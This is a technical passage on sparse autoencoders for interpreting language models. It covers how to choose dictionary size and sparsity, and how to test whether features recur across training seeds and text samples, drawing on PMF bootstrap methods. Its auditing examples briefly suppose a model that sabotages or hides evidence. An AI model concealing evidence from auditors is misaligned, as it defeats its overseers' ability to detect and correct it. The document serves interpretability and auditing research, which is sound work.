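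The Baltimore analysis also exposed a weakness in bootstrap intervals. For comparison, Jin and colleagues ran an ordinary least-squares factorization with and without a penalty on large values. Both versions had very narrow bootstrap intervals, but their estimates differed by far more than those intervals allowed. Resampling varied the data but not the penalty, so the intervals left out a choice that affected the estimates more than noise did. Setting an SAE's sparsity is the same kind of choice, and resampling the text at a fixed sparsity would leave it out too.

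## Choosing how many features a sparse dictionary should have

Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose both a dictionary size, $K$, and a sparsity level, $L_0$. $K$ is the number of features available, and $L_0$ is the average number active on a token. An SAE with 8,192 features and an $L_0$ of 64 rebuilds each activation from about 64 directions, but it can use a different set for each token. A PMF analyst only has to choose the number of factors, because every factor can contribute to every sample.

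A TopK SAE uses the same number of active features on every token. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a variant called BatchTopK, which fixes only the average over a batch, so some tokens can use more features than others. The dictionary size is a training setting, not the number of features the model actually has, which nobody knows.

### Why expected Q gives no answer

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 8,192 features on 512-dimensional activations from Pythia-70m, a small language model. If each token is a sample and each dimension is a species, the PMF formula for $n$ tokens gives

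$$Q_{\text{exp}} = 512n - 8192(n + 512) = -7680n - 4{,}194{,}304$$

This is negative however many tokens there are, because the formula allows 8,192 freely fitted contributions for every 512 data values. An obvious repair is to count only the 64 contributions that aren't zero:

$$Q_{\text{exp}} = 512n - 64n - 8192 \times 512 = 448n - 4{,}194{,}304$$

The result is now positive for anything over about 9,400 tokens. But the repaired formula treats the 64 active features as fixed in advance, when there are about $10^{161}$ ways to choose them from 8,192. Being able to choose the features also reduces the misfit. If an activation were pure noise with a variance of 1 in each dimension, a direction picked in advance would remove about 1 unit of squared error, while the best of 8,192 random directions would remove about 14. There may also be no single correct set of 64. *Toward Identifiable Sparse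 Autoencoders* (2026) explains that several sparse codes can represent the same activation equally well, even with a fixed dictionary.

The method would fail even with a better count, because activations have no measurement error by which to scale the misfit. An auditor could make the ratio of $Q$ to its expected value equal 1 or 100 just by assuming a different uncertainty.

PMF analysts also watch how quickly the misfit falls as they add factors, which doesn't require an error scale. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs for one layer of the smallest GPT-2, with dictionaries that doubled from 768 features up to 98,304. The mean squared error fell from 2.72 to 2.22, 1.89, 1.63, 1.46, 1.33, 1.21 and finally 1.14. Each doubling helped a little less than the one before, and there is no obvious place to stop.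 In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) report that their training loss for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet fell roughly as a power law in the amount of computation, which also has no bend to mark the right size.

### What larger dictionaries add

Some features in a larger dictionary are new. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, and the two larger ones had a group of earthquake features with no nearby counterpart in the smallest. Others are narrower versions of features in a smaller dictionary, which is called feature splitting. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE became two features in the next and eleven in the largest.

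Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to tell these cases apart. They insert a feature from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already had the information, and the combined SAE now includes it twice. Features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error. By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE were missing from the 768-feature SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure".

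Researchers have also found compound features, which each represent a combination of simpler ones. For example, if a model represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six features can describe a blue square with two active features, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can give each combination its own feature, so that only one is active at a time. The second dictionary is sparser, so training may favour it, although it contains nothing new.

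Leask and colleagues looked for such compounds in GPT-2 by training a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of the first. It broke an "Einstein" feature into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. But the parts accounted for only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown is far from complete.

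Leask and colleagues conclude that SAE features are not canonical units, which they define as a unique and complete set of units that can't be divided further. If they are right, no single number of features is correct, and an auditor can only choose one that suits the task. Their evidence comes from two language models and doesn't include very large SAEs.

Many researchers train several sizes and choose by judgement. *Med-SegLens* (2026), on medical image models, tried dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as wide as the activations and chose 16. The smallest gave broad, blurred features, while the largest split them and left many dead (never active). *Beyond Top Words* (2026), on text collections, recommends only 4 or 8 active features per document to keep the vocabulary easy to audit. Higher settings cover more topics, but a larger share of the features fail validation.

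Choosing a dictionary size requires a score that doesn't improve with size alone. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) measured how well features match concepts that people labelled in images. An untrained SAE's scores rose steadily as its dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 features, because a larger set of random features is more likely to contain a close match by chance.

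### Counting bits instead of misfit

An early attempt at a principled rule came from Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*. They treat an SAE as a way of sending activations to someone who already has the decoder. For each token, the sender has to say which features are active and how strongly. This takes at most about

$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 K)$$

bits, where $DL$ stands for description length and $B$ is the number of bits for each strength. The term $\log_2 K$ is the cost of naming a feature, 13 bits in a dictionary of 8,192. It therefore charges for the choice of features that expected $Q$ leaves out.

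For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 features, 65 of them active, and 7 bits for each active feature's strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 activation values directly would take 5,376. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible 128-token text. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but their formula gives about 2,006. The SAE still needs the fewest bits, though it has the advantage of not having to reproduce the activations exactly.

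To choose a dictionary, the researcher sets a tolerance for the reconstruction error, trains SAEs of various sizes and sparsities that meet it, and picks the one with the shortest description. On images of handwritten digits, the chosen SAE's features looked like pen strokes. Sparser SAEs learned nearly whole digits, and denser ones learned small fragments.

The rule can also determine when a feature should split. Suppose concepts A and B each occur on 10 percent of tokens. An SAE can learn two features, one for each concept, or three: A alone, B alone, and both together. Using three always lowers $L_0$, because a token with both concepts needs one feature instead of two. But if A and B are independent, encoding which features are active takes about 0.94 bits per token with two features and 0.95 with three, so the rule favors two. If A and B occur together on 8 percent of tokens, two features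 still take about 0.94 bits but three take only 0.69, so the compound feature is worth adding.

The method's weak point is its tolerance, which is as arbitrary as the error scale was for expected $Q$. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) also objects that the method can't choose $L_0$ once the dictionary size is fixed, because it compares only SAEs with nearly equal error, and changing $L_0$ changes the error.

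### The damage from too few active features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a wrong $L_0$ makes the features wrong. They built artificial activations from 50 known features, with an average of 11 active at a time, and trained an SAE that could use only 5 at a time. Its mean squared error was 2.73, while an SAE with the 50 correct directions and the same limit had a higher error of 4.88.

The trained SAE did better because it mixed features. When an SAE can't use all the features an input needs, it benefits from directions that combine pieces of several features that tend to occur together and subtract pieces of features that rarely do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when an SAE's $L_0$ is below the true $L_0$, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum, so training moves away from it wherever it starts. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) reaches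 a similar conclusion in a simplified model, where the benefit of bundling concepts depends on how often they occur together.

Too high an $L_0$ also causes mixing, but is less harmful. At 18 active features, many of the learned features were still correct, while at 5 every one was affected. Starting training with $L_0$ too high and lowering it to 11 recovered the right features, but starting too low and raising it didn't. An auditor who uses a dictionary with too low an $L_0$ might label a direction "security bypass" when it also contains parts of whatever usually accompanies a security bypass. Steering the model along that direction would change several things at once.

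Mixed directions share components, so they overlap more than pure ones do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore suggest measuring the average overlap between all pairs of feature directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(\mathbf{w}_i, \mathbf{w}_j)\right|$$

On artificial data, the overlap between features is lowest at the true $L_0$. In SAEs with 32,768 features trained on two language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the overlap rose sharply once $L_0$ fell below about 200. The features also worked best in small classifiers for known properties of the text at roughly that $L_0$. Many public SAEs have an $L_0$ below 100.

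The measure is better at ruling out $L_0$ values that are too low than at finding the best one. For one Gemma layer, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range. In another layer, some features seemed purer at an $L_0$ of 750 than at 200 and others seemed more mixed, so a single value may not suit every feature.

Too few active features may also explain much of the splitting. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 percent of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every larger one. Some broad features disappeared as dictionaries grew and then came back. With 512 features, the SAE had one that was active on nearly all words beginning with "a". With 2,048, it had separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", and the general "a"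 feature missed most of those words. With 131,072, it had both the specific features and a general one that was active on at least 93 percent of each group. When Peng and colleagues raised the number of active features in the smaller SAEs from 32 to 128, the same as in the largest, the broad features no longer disappeared.

This is the best evidence so far that a stable set of features exists. It may also bear on the GPT-2 results, because the SAEs that Leask and colleagues compared had only 35 to 44 active features at every size. But Peng and colleagues studied embeddings rather than activations inside a model that generates text, and about 30 percent of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs did not persist.

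### Stopping when new features fail to recur

In the Sacramento data, the best argument against a seventh factor was that it did not recur reliably. Checking for recurrence is a part of PMF practice that doesn't require estimates of measurement error, so an auditor can try it on an SAE. Work on ordinary non-negative factorization gives it some support. In *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause*, Khalafyan, Allahverdyan and Hovhannisyan (2025) choose the number of parts in sets of images by testing how well the parts predict pixels. Near the chosen number, the parts are also stable across random starts and weak noise. However, the chosen number can be too low, as it was for an artificial set of stick figures built from 17 parts, where it was 14.

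Lim and colleagues applied a recurrence test to SAEs with three sparsity levels. They trained three SAEs at each level on a billion tokens, changing only the seed, and called a feature stable if it had a close match in both of the other SAEs.

| Active features per token | Stable features | Dead features | Features active at least 100 times in 1.31 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.2% | 0.17% | 97.3% |
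| 128 | 55.7% | 1.4% | 89.4% |
| 256 | 3.4% | 69.3% | 21.4% |

Dead features explain only part of the collapse in stability at 256. Among features active often enough to count, only about 16 percent were stable. Setting a separate matching threshold for each sparsity level didn't eliminate the difference either. All the runs used the data in the same order, which probably makes features easier to match, so the figures for 64 and 128 may be somewhat too high.

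Gerasimov and colleagues found the same trend over a narrower range. In GPT-2 SAEs with 16,384 features, the stable share fell from 61.9 percent at 32 active features to 56.0 at 48, 52.2 at 64 and 49.9 at 80. An auditor who only maximized stability would therefore choose the lowest $L_0$ available. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right, that would be a mistake, because too low an $L_0$ pushes every training run towards mixed features, and these will pass the recurrence test if they are similar across runs. The elbow near 200 shows that an auditor should settle $L_0$ by some other test before using recurrence to choose the dictionary size, though the value doesn't transfer directly to Pythia-70m, since the activations of Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b have at least four times as many dimensions.

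The effect of dictionary size on the stable share varies by model and layer. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 features. From the smallest to the largest, the stable share rose from 33.9 to 38.7 percent at layer 4 of GPT-2 but fell from 68.1 to 50.9 percent at layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B.

Extra features can still be useful when the share of stable features falls. The PMF test is whether the added factors recur, and the published shares allow a rough answer. At the Gemma layer, the number of stable features grew from about 11,200 to 20,600 and then 33,400 as the dictionary doubled. The last doubling added 32,768 features and raised the stable count by about 12,700, a yield of 39 percent. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the yield fell from 62 percent for the previous doubling to 6 percent for the last, which added only about 2,100 stable features. A recurrence rule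 would stop at 32,768 features for Pythia, but it gives no clear stopping point for Gemma.

### Rare features

Stability also depends on how common a feature is. In the GPT-2 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues studied, unstable features were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8 percent of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Since larger dictionaries add mostly rarer features, the yield of stable features is likely to fall as the dictionary grows, and a strict recurrence rule will stop that growth early. It could leave out the features an auditor needs, because sabotage or concealing evidence may be rare in the SAE's training text.

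Templeton and colleagues measured how large a dictionary must be to have a feature for a concept of a given rarity. They checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. By that rule, a dictionary with 16,384 live features would probably miss a concept that occurs once in a million tokens. Finding it would take roughly a million live features. A dictionary's total size can be misleading, because 65 percent of the features in the 34-million-feature SAE were dead, leaving about 12 million live ones.

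Training computation rises faster than dictionary size. Templeton and colleagues note that it grows with the number of features times the number of training steps. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, the training data must grow with the dictionary too. A concept ten times rarer would then need about a hundred times the computation.

Rare features have no theoretical guarantee of recovery either. Peng and colleagues prove that a dictionary of size $m$ recovers a feature if its frequency exceeds some multiple of the combined frequency of all features after the $m$ most common. Common features easily meet this condition, but a rare one may not meet it until the dictionary's size is far larger than the feature's frequency rank.

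An auditor would therefore do better to set the dictionary size by the rarest concept the audit has to detect, and then test whether each relevant feature recurs. If those features recur, a low overall stability score would not justify discarding the dictionary. Failing to find a feature for a concept is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them in a dictionary of 34 million features. Several broader features can also represent a concept together. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together represent New York City.

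## Retraining and resampling to see which features recur

An auditor can test whether a feature recurs by retraining the SAE from a different random initialization, retraining it on a new sample of text, or measuring the finished feature on a new sample of text. Each method measures a different uncertainty, so readers need to know which one an interval covers to interpret it.

### Three kinds of repetition

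| What changes | What stays the same | What the results show |
|---|---|---|
| The seed | Training text and settings | Whether training reaches the same features from another start |
| The training text | Seed and settings | Whether other text would have produced the same features |
| The evaluation text | The trained SAE | How precisely the auditor has measured this SAE's features |

When SAE researchers retrain to see which features recur, they mostly change the seed. Gerasimov et al. and Lim et al. also trained every run on the same text in the same order, so only the starting values differed. A second auditor would probably use different text, or at least the same text in a different order, and might find fewer of the same features.

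The SAE version of the PMF bootstrap would resample the training text by drawing documents with replacement, train a new SAE on each draw and match the features. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, though some researchers have varied the amount or kind of training text.

Resampling only the evaluation text takes far less compute than retraining. Suppose an auditor runs one SAE on 1,000 transcripts and a feature is active in 120 of them. Resampling the transcripts gives a 95% interval of about 10 to 14 percent for the share in which the feature is active. The interval would be just as narrow if no other training run had produced that feature, because it measures only variation across transcripts.

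Duan and Qiu (2026), in *ECG-InterpBench*, separate these uncertainties. The benchmark covers 450 SAEs trained on six models that read electrocardiograms. Its main intervals come from resampling the test patients 2,000 times and, as Duan and Qiu state, are conditional on the SAE weights. A separate bootstrap resamples the five layer depths and three seeds, but three seeds allow only ten different resamples, so it provides little information about how much seeds matter.

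An auditor who changes the seed and the training text together measures the total variation but can't tell how much comes from each. Separating the two requires extra runs, some that change only the seed and others that change only the text.

### Why the unit should be a document

Tokens from one document share a subject and a style, so they carry less information than the same number of tokens from separate documents. In an invented example, a collection has 1,000 documents of 500 tokens each, and a cricket feature is active on 50 tokens in each of 10 documents, or 500 tokens in total. Resampling tokens gives a standard error of about 22 active tokens, or 4.5 percent. Resampling documents gives about 157, or 31 percent, because one draw might contain six cricket documents and the next fourteen. The interval from resampling tokens is therefore about seven times too narrow.

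The choice of resampling unit also matters for training text. If the auditor draws whole documents, each document is missing from about 37 percent of resamples, so a feature that depends on a single document will often disappear. Such a feature is unlikely to disappear if the auditor draws individual tokens, because every resample then contains part of nearly every document.

PMF users draw blocks of consecutive days for the same reason, but they have to decide how long a block should be. The EPA software calculates a suggested block length using a method Politis and White published in 2004, and the EPA lists this calculation among the reported issues with version 5.0. Auditors don't have to estimate a length because documents have natural boundaries, but a single document can be too small a unit. Fifty copies of one press release belong in the same unit, and so do twenty transcripts generated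 from one test scenario.

Biologists who use SAEs already work this way. Duan and Qiu's test set has 3,325 recordings from 2,862 patients, and each draw takes all of a patient's recordings together. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) study a model that predicts protein structures. They resample whole proteins because the amino acids within one protein are not independent. One of their features was active on nine of the 23 copies of the HRD motif, a short sequence. They estimate that the feature picks out the motif's histidine 114 times more often than chance would among histidines, with a 95% interval from 68 to 178. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) applied the same principle to dividing their data in *Structure, Not Sequence*, keeping every protein entirely in either the training set or the test set.

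### Matching the features of two SAEs

SAE features, like PMF factors, come out of each fit in an arbitrary order, so the auditor has to match them. SAE researchers usually compare decoder directions rather than activity across samples, which means they don't have to run any text. The simplest procedure has four steps:

1. Scale every decoder direction in both SAEs to length one.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the feature and every feature in the other SAE.
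3. Take the highest value.
4. Count the feature as matched if that value is at least 0.7.

Gerasimov et al. and Lim et al. both use this best-match rule. Its weakness is that several features can match the same partner. If one SAE has a single feature for legal language and another has three, all three might count as having recurred.

One-to-one assignment prevents this. A standard method called the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing of the two dictionaries with the highest total similarity, and the researcher then applies the threshold to each pair. But the best total can require a bad match for an individual feature. Suppose features $a_1$ and $a_2$ have these similarities to $b_1$ and $b_2$ in another SAE:

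| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| $a_2$ | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Pairing $a_1$ with $b_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_2$ gives a total similarity of 1.0, while swapping the partners gives 1.2. The algorithm therefore assigns $a_1$ to $b_2$, and $a_1$ counts as unmatched even though its similarity to $b_1$ is 0.9. Duplicates cause a similar problem, so Jedryszek and Crook merge directions with a similarity above 0.95 before they assign partners.

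*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses a stricter version. It runs the assignment once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions, which determine when a feature becomes active. A feature counts as shared only if both assignments match it to the same feature, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Choosing between best match and one-to-one assignment makes little difference in practice. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched to one-to-one assignment, the matched features overlapped by 97.8 percent with those from best match. Paulo and Belrose found almost the same share of common features with either method.

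The threshold matters more. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so two features that both match a third can be at right angles to each other. Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising the threshold lowers the share of stable features for every type of SAE they tested, but doesn't change their ranking. Some researchers ignore the sign of the cosine and so count a direction and its opposite as one feature. This makes sense for methods whose activations can be negative, but SAE activations can't, so opposite directions represent different things.

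A match at a cosine of 0.7 is very unlikely to be a coincidence in a space with many dimensions. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to a given feature would typically have a cosine of about 0.14. Lim and colleagues rotated one dictionary at random before comparing it with another, and no pair reached 0.7. Average similarities are easier to misread, because even unrelated dictionaries score above zero. Duan and Qiu therefore report how far the average exceeds the level from random pairings. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* also recommends a random baseline, and describes cases where reconstruction seemed to have converged but the dictionaries were hardly more alike than random ones.

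Features with similar directions may still behave differently, so Lim and colleagues also compared when matched features were active. The median correlation between a stable feature's activations and its partner's was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. This is good evidence that the matching rule usually picks the right partner, but it doesn't show that the two features have the same effect on the model.

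Researchers also summarize matches in different ways. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three numbers for each pair of SAEs: the average best similarity, the share of features whose best similarity exceeds 0.7, and the share that pass the stricter encoder and decoder test. These numbers are not interchangeable, so an auditor who quotes a figure for "consistency" has to say which one it is.

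### How much recurs when only the seed changes

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one component of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. By their strict rule, the SAEs shared 42 percent of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on a component of Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent.

They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia component. On average, about 35 percent of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

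Many of the unmatched features still had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for how well it predicted the feature's activity, but the feature's similarity to the partner the algorithm assigned it was only about 0.10. A single training run can therefore miss features that an auditor would want.

Paulo and Belrose also warn that comparisons between public SAEs can be misleading. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so similarities between the features of different layers may come partly from the shared seed.

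Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. They argue in *Position* that researchers can achieve high consistency with the right type of SAE and settings, and should report it routinely. For TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M, they found an average similarity of 0.80 between features matched one-to-one across training runs.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The average similarity would be 0.80 if every feature scored 0.80, but it could also be 0.80 if only a third of them scored above 0.7. Song and colleagues also tried a range of settings and kept those with the highest consistency across three runs, so 0.80 is close to a best case. Their SAEs were half the size of the smaller ones that Paulo and Belrose used, and overlap falls as SAEs get larger.

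Their theoretical argument doesn't reach real models. They show that two TopK SAEs must learn the same features if they reconstruct the data perfectly, each activation has only one possible sparse code, and the data contain enough combinations of features. The sufficient number of combinations in their theorem is

$$k\binom{K}{k}^2$$

where $K$ is the dictionary size and $k$ the number of active features. For 64 active features out of 16,384, that is more than $10^{360}$. The true requirement may be far lower, since their small simulation worked well with about a twentieth of the number in the theorem. But real SAEs don't reconstruct activations perfectly either.

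The features of very small dictionaries recur reliably. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes a 15-feature SAE for sentences in a model's reasoning. Across five seeds, an average of 93.3 percent of features matched between pairs of runs. An SAE the size of a typical PMF solution can therefore have features about as repeatable as PMF factors.

Stability also depends on the type of SAE, but greater stability often involves a trade-off. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, 81 percent of features were stable in the original kind of SAE, which has a penalty on activity, at about 62 active features per token. In a TopK SAE with 64 active features, 52 percent were stable. However, the TopK SAE explained 89 percent of the variance in the activations, while the original kind explained only 83 percent.

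### Ninety-six runs of the same SAE

The largest experiment measured how often each feature reappeared across training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features and was trained on a billion tokens. They took one SAE as the reference and, for each of its features, counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match. The average reappearance rate was about 0.75. Just over half of the features recurred in at least 95 percent of the runs, and about 10 percent recurred in no more than 5 percent.

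The procedure was repeated on a GPT-2 with random weights to check that the method wasn't just detecting an artifact of SAE training. The share of stable features fell sharply, so feature recurrence distinguishes the trained model from the random one, which automatic labels don't do reliably.

They also tested how much the unstable features matter by masking them, which means setting their activations to zero. They masked stable and unstable features in separate tests, using four times as many unstable ones because those are less active. Masking the unstable features changed the reconstruction only slightly and had a modest effect on the model's next-token predictions, while masking the stable ones did much more damage.

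This result makes the average unstable feature less worrying, but it is weaker evidence about a particular feature in an audit, because the test masked random groups of features and averaged the damage over ordinary text. A feature that is active only when a model hides evidence could matter a lot on those few tokens without affecting the average.

The labels of unstable features also tend to be less interesting. Among features with reasonably accurate labels, 39 percent of the unstable ones had a label containing the word "substring", compared with 11 percent of the stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4 percent of the unstable labels and 32 percent of the stable ones. Given only the labels, GPT-5 sorted 100 features into the two groups with 88 percent accuracy. But the test left out features with intermediate rates, which would have been harder to sort.

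Discarding features that don't recur across seeds can remove the ones a specialist is looking for. In their work on protein models, Jedryszek and Crook had 17 features that passed a language model's test of whether their examples shared a pattern. Five of those features appeared to mark functional sites, such as places where a protein binds zinc. Requiring an average similarity of at least 0.5 across seeds would have removed four of the five. The sample is small, and the SAE used 256 of its 2,048 features at once, which may itself reduce stability.

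Rarity is probably part of the reason some features don't recur when an SAE is retrained. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, features active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 to their matches in another training run. The most common features, active more than 26,700 times per million, averaged 0.96.

### How many runs an auditor needs

If a feature has a match in $X$ of $N$ other runs, the estimated reappearance rate is $X/N$. When the runs are independent, $X$ has a binomial distribution, and an exact interval follows from it. A feature with true rate $p$ recurs in all $N$ runs with probability $p^N$. The lower end of the 95% interval after a perfect record is the rate at which such a record would have a probability of 2.5 percent:

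$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.025^{1/N}$$

| Other runs | Lower limit if all contain a match | Upper limit if none does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 95 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The original SAE doesn't count as one of the runs, so finding a feature in 2 out of 2 runs requires three SAEs. Many studies train exactly three. By averaging over thousands of features, they can estimate the share of recurring features in a whole dictionary fairly well, but they reveal little about any one feature. A feature that recurs only half the time has a one in four chance of appearing in both runs. Showing that a feature's recurrence rate is at least 0.9 requires finding it in all of 36 runs.

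A feature's recurrence rate is less certain when the feature is missing from some runs. If it matches in 8 of 10 runs, the interval for that rate is 0.44 to 0.97, so the feature could appear less than half the time or almost always.

Comparing every pair of SAEs doesn't narrow the interval. Nine SAEs form 36 pairs, but a feature in one of them still has only eight independent chances to recur.

The interval also assumes that the auditor chose the feature before looking at its record. Someone who searches thousands of features for those with perfect records will find many whose records are perfect partly by chance, and the stated lower limit will be too high for some of them. The simplest remedy is to choose the features first and then count matches in new runs.

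Most features in the 96-run experiment recurred in either very few runs or nearly all of them. For a typical feature from such a dictionary, ten matches out of ten are therefore stronger evidence than the lower limit of 0.69 suggests. An auditor could get a narrower interval by using the distribution of recurrence rates across the whole dictionary as a prior, but this assumes that the feature resembles the others, which is doubtful for a rare one.

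### Changing the amount and kind of text

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, come closest to testing the effect of the training text. They trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B. "Same partner" means that the encoder and decoder assignments agree. A strict match also requires both similarities to exceed 0.7.

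| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, strict match | ReLU, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 47.3% |

With 5 million tokens, two thirds of the BatchTopK SAE's features already had a recognizable partner, but almost none had a close match. Its reconstruction was still near the reference level, so a good reconstruction score is poor evidence that individual features would recur.

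Partners that are not close matches can also differ in meaning. In one example from Ghosh and colleagues, a pair had a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, but its label was about medical topics such as cancer in the small run and about mathematical expressions and code in the reference. The encoder and decoder assignments agreed on this pair.

The seed probably doesn't explain the low match rates. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the feature has the same position number in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless both SAEs had the same starting values.

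The length of training might explain some of it. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of optimization steps fixed, but also that they used each selected activation only once. With batches of 2,048, 5 million activations allow about 2,400 steps, while 500 million allow about 244,000. If the smaller runs were that much shorter, the 2 percent partly reflects unfinished training. Comparing two 500-million-token SAEs trained on different text would help show how high the match rate can go.

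The kind of training text can also affect how many features recur. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) compares SAEs trained on text the model generated with SAEs trained on a set of instructions. For Pythia 2.8B, SAEs trained on the model's own text shared 29 percent of their features across seeds, compared with 22 percent for those trained on instructions. For Pythia 1.4B, the figure was 71 percent in both cases. Because a feature's reappearance rate can depend on the training corpus, an auditor has to report the corpus along with the rate.

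### Combining several runs

Someone who has already trained several SAEs can combine their features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from independent training runs, removed near-duplicates and estimated how often each remaining feature recurred. They built a new SAE from the 16,384 most frequent features and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

The resulting SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. It scored slightly higher on automatic labelling (0.850 against 0.818) and slightly lower on two tests of whether its features can change specific behaviours. An SAE built from the least frequent features did worse than one that started from random values and had the same short training.

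A modest number of source SAEs was enough to eliminate most unstable features. But the brief final training made some of the chosen features less likely to recur, so an auditor would have to measure their recurrence rates again in the finished SAE. Pooling also favours common features, so an auditor looking for a rare behaviour should search the whole pool before discarding features that appeared only once or twice.

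### Predicting recurrence from one run

Lim and colleagues tried to avoid retraining. For each feature in a single SAE, they calculated six statistics: how often it was active, how strongly, how much it helped the reconstruction, two properties of its encoder, and how close its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary were. They then used these statistics to predict which features were stable across three seeds, with a simple classifier.

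The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.869, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing would score 0.5. Activity frequency alone reached 0.610. The best single predictor was the closeness of a feature's neighbours, at 0.816, and features with closer neighbours were more stable. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more room for different choices of direction.

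| Where they applied a classifier fitted on Pythia-70m | AUROC | AUROC when fitted on the target itself |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, 1 billion tokens | 0.846 | 0.852 |
| Pythia-410m, 500 million tokens | 0.819 | 0.831 |
| GPT-2 small, 500 million tokens | 0.772 | 0.823 |

These figures use statistics rescaled to the target SAE, and the rescaling doesn't require knowing which of its features are stable. Rescaling hardly mattered for the Pythia models, but without it the score for GPT-2 was 0.414, worse than guessing, because one of the statistics varied 142 times as much in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70m. The classifier also transferred poorly between stages of training. When Lim and colleagues fitted it after 50 million tokens and applied it after a billion, it scored at most 0.697. They haven't tested it on other layers or other types of SAE.

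The score also comes from an easier task than an auditor faces, because the classifier never had to rank features that recurred in only one of the two other runs. Its "stable" examples were features that recurred in both, and with only two runs to check, some must have done so by chance. Prediction improved slightly when Lim and colleagues used five seeds instead of three, as one would expect with more reliably labeled examples.

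A high AUROC shows that the classifier ranks features well, but it doesn't show that the scores are reappearance rates. An auditor could use the classifier to decide which features to examine first, or to flag a doubtful one when retraining is impossible. The auditor would still need new runs to show that a particular feature recurs.

### How far the bootstrap transfers

Resampling the evaluation text works for SAEs with almost no changes. Audit transcripts, like air samples, are limited in number, and the calculation takes little compute. The auditor only has to resample whole transcripts or scenarios and state that the SAE was held fixed.

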